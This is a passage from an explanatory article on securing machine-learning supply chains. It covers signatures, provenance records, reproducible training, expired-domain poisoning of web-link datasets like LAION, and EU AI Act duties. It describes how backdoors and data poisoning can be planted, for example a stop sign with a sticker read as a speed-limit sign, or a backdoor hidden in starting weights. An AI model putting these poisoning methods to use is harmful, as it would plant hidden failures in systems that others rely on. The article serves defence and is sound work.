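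The user has to compare the identity in the certificate with the one they expected. Someone looking for OpenAI's Privacy Filter would have had to notice that the copy's signature, if it had one, belonged to an unrelated account. If the publisher is unknown and uses an anonymous email address, a signature shows only that the same account signed this model and earlier ones.

Attackers can also take over an honest publisher's account or release system. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a June 2026 attack on ordinary software packages, in which attackers hijacked the credentials for publishing under the name "redhat-cloud-services" and released malicious versions of 32 packages. The malicious versions carried signatures under SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, so a user who checked those signatures would have had no reason to reject the packages.

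Attackers can also target a repository's own tools. Hugging Face has a program that converts models to a safer file format and suggests the converted version to the model's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate this program, which would have let an attacker replace the models of owners who trusted it.

### Records of training and repeated training

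A publisher can also release a provenance record, which describes how they made the model. A useful record lists the hash of every data file, the version of the training code, the settings, the random starting values and any earlier model that the publisher built on. If someone later discovers that a dataset is poisoned, these records show which models were trained on it.

The user can also use the record to find the original model to compare with a fine-tuned one. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires the original weights because no scan can prove a model safe.

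A dishonest publisher can lie in the record, for example by training on stop signs with yellow stickers but listing only the clean pictures. Someone could check the record by repeating the training it describes and seeing whether this produces the same weights.

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics processors split sums into parts and may add them in a different order each time. The differences grow over millions of training steps, so two runs can end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either. The hashes then don't match, and the user cannot easily tell whether rounding or a backdoor is the cause, even by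 comparing accuracy on clean pictures.

Publishers can force the computer to add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Repeating the training still takes about as much computation as the original run, which most users chose a pretrained model to avoid. One independent organisation could repeat the training on behalf of everyone else.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in a model's random starting weights, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed. Anyone who repeats the training from the same weights will reproduce the backdoor. Ruling this out would require random numbers from a source the publisher can't influence.

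The table shows what each check can catch on its own.

| | Hash | Signature tied to an identity | Training record | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File swapped in transit | Yes, if the hash came by a separate route | Yes | Only if the record is signed and includes the model's hash | Yes, if training is exactly repeatable |
| Impersonated publisher | No | Yes, if the user knows which identity to expect | No, an impersonator can copy or invent one | Only if the model doesn't match its record |
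| Dishonest original publisher | No | No, but it may show who is responsible | No, the publisher can lie | Yes, if the listed data and random values are clean |
| Honest publisher, poisoned data | No | No | No, but it helps to trace affected models later | No, the same data produce the same backdoor |

In the last case, every statement the publisher makes may be true, so the user has to rely on inspecting the data or testing the model for a backdoor. Gu and colleagues recommend signatures so that users can securely get models from authors they trust, and they treat models from unknown authors as a separate and harder problem.

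### Datasets made of web links

The publishers of some large image datasets release only a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the pictures themselves. A signature on the list shows that nobody has changed the addresses or captions, but the pictures at those addresses can change at any time.

When a domain name expires because its owner stopped paying for it, anyone can buy it. The buyer then controls what later users of the dataset download from addresses on that domain. An attacker can't alter the dataset's captions but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack. To make a model read stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed limit signs, the attacker would look for addresses with the caption "speed limit sign" and put pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers there. The publisher has done nothing wrong, and people who downloaded the dataset before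 the attacker replaced the images have clean copies.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on expired domain names and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned pictures. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents, though for a different kind of model and attack.

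The publisher can include a hash of each picture in the list, and users can discard pictures that don't match. This works if the pictures were clean when the publisher calculated the hashes, but it also removes harmless pictures that a website has resized or compressed again. Storing the pictures with the list avoids this problem, but takes much more space and may infringe copyright. A provenance record needs hashes of the pictures that the publisher actually used, not just the name of the linked dataset, because two people who download it in different years may get different pictures.

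### Standards and law

Most of these checks are voluntary. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends, but does not require, that dataset publishers provide hashes and that users verify their downloads. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists supply-chain weaknesses and poisoning as separate risks in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, so a company that deals with one may still have to deal with the other.

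Repositories differ in what they verify. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with a key registered to their account, but the key alone doesn't establish a real name. Microsoft is stricter on Foundry, its platform for companies that build with AI. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Foundry's measures include checking where models come from and admitting only trusted publishers. Microsoft is also working on signatures and automatic analysis of weights. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* reports that Microsoft advises scanning every upload and warning users that third-party models may be unsafe. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft recommends AI agents as auditors without giving detection rates, false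 alarm rates or costs.

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this must include measures against manipulation of training data (data poisoning) and of pretrained components (model poisoning). The duty falls mainly on the company that puts the finished system on the market, even if someone else published the model inside it. Article 25 requires that company to have a written agreement with its suppliers, but exempts those who release components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that uses a free image classifier from an anonymous account may therefore be responsible for the classifier's security without a contract with the person who made it.

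The traffic-sign classifier in a car falls largely outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act because vehicles have their own approval rules. Lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those rules. For other high-risk systems, the Act as passed in 2024 was to apply from 2 August 2026 for most uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so companies should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.
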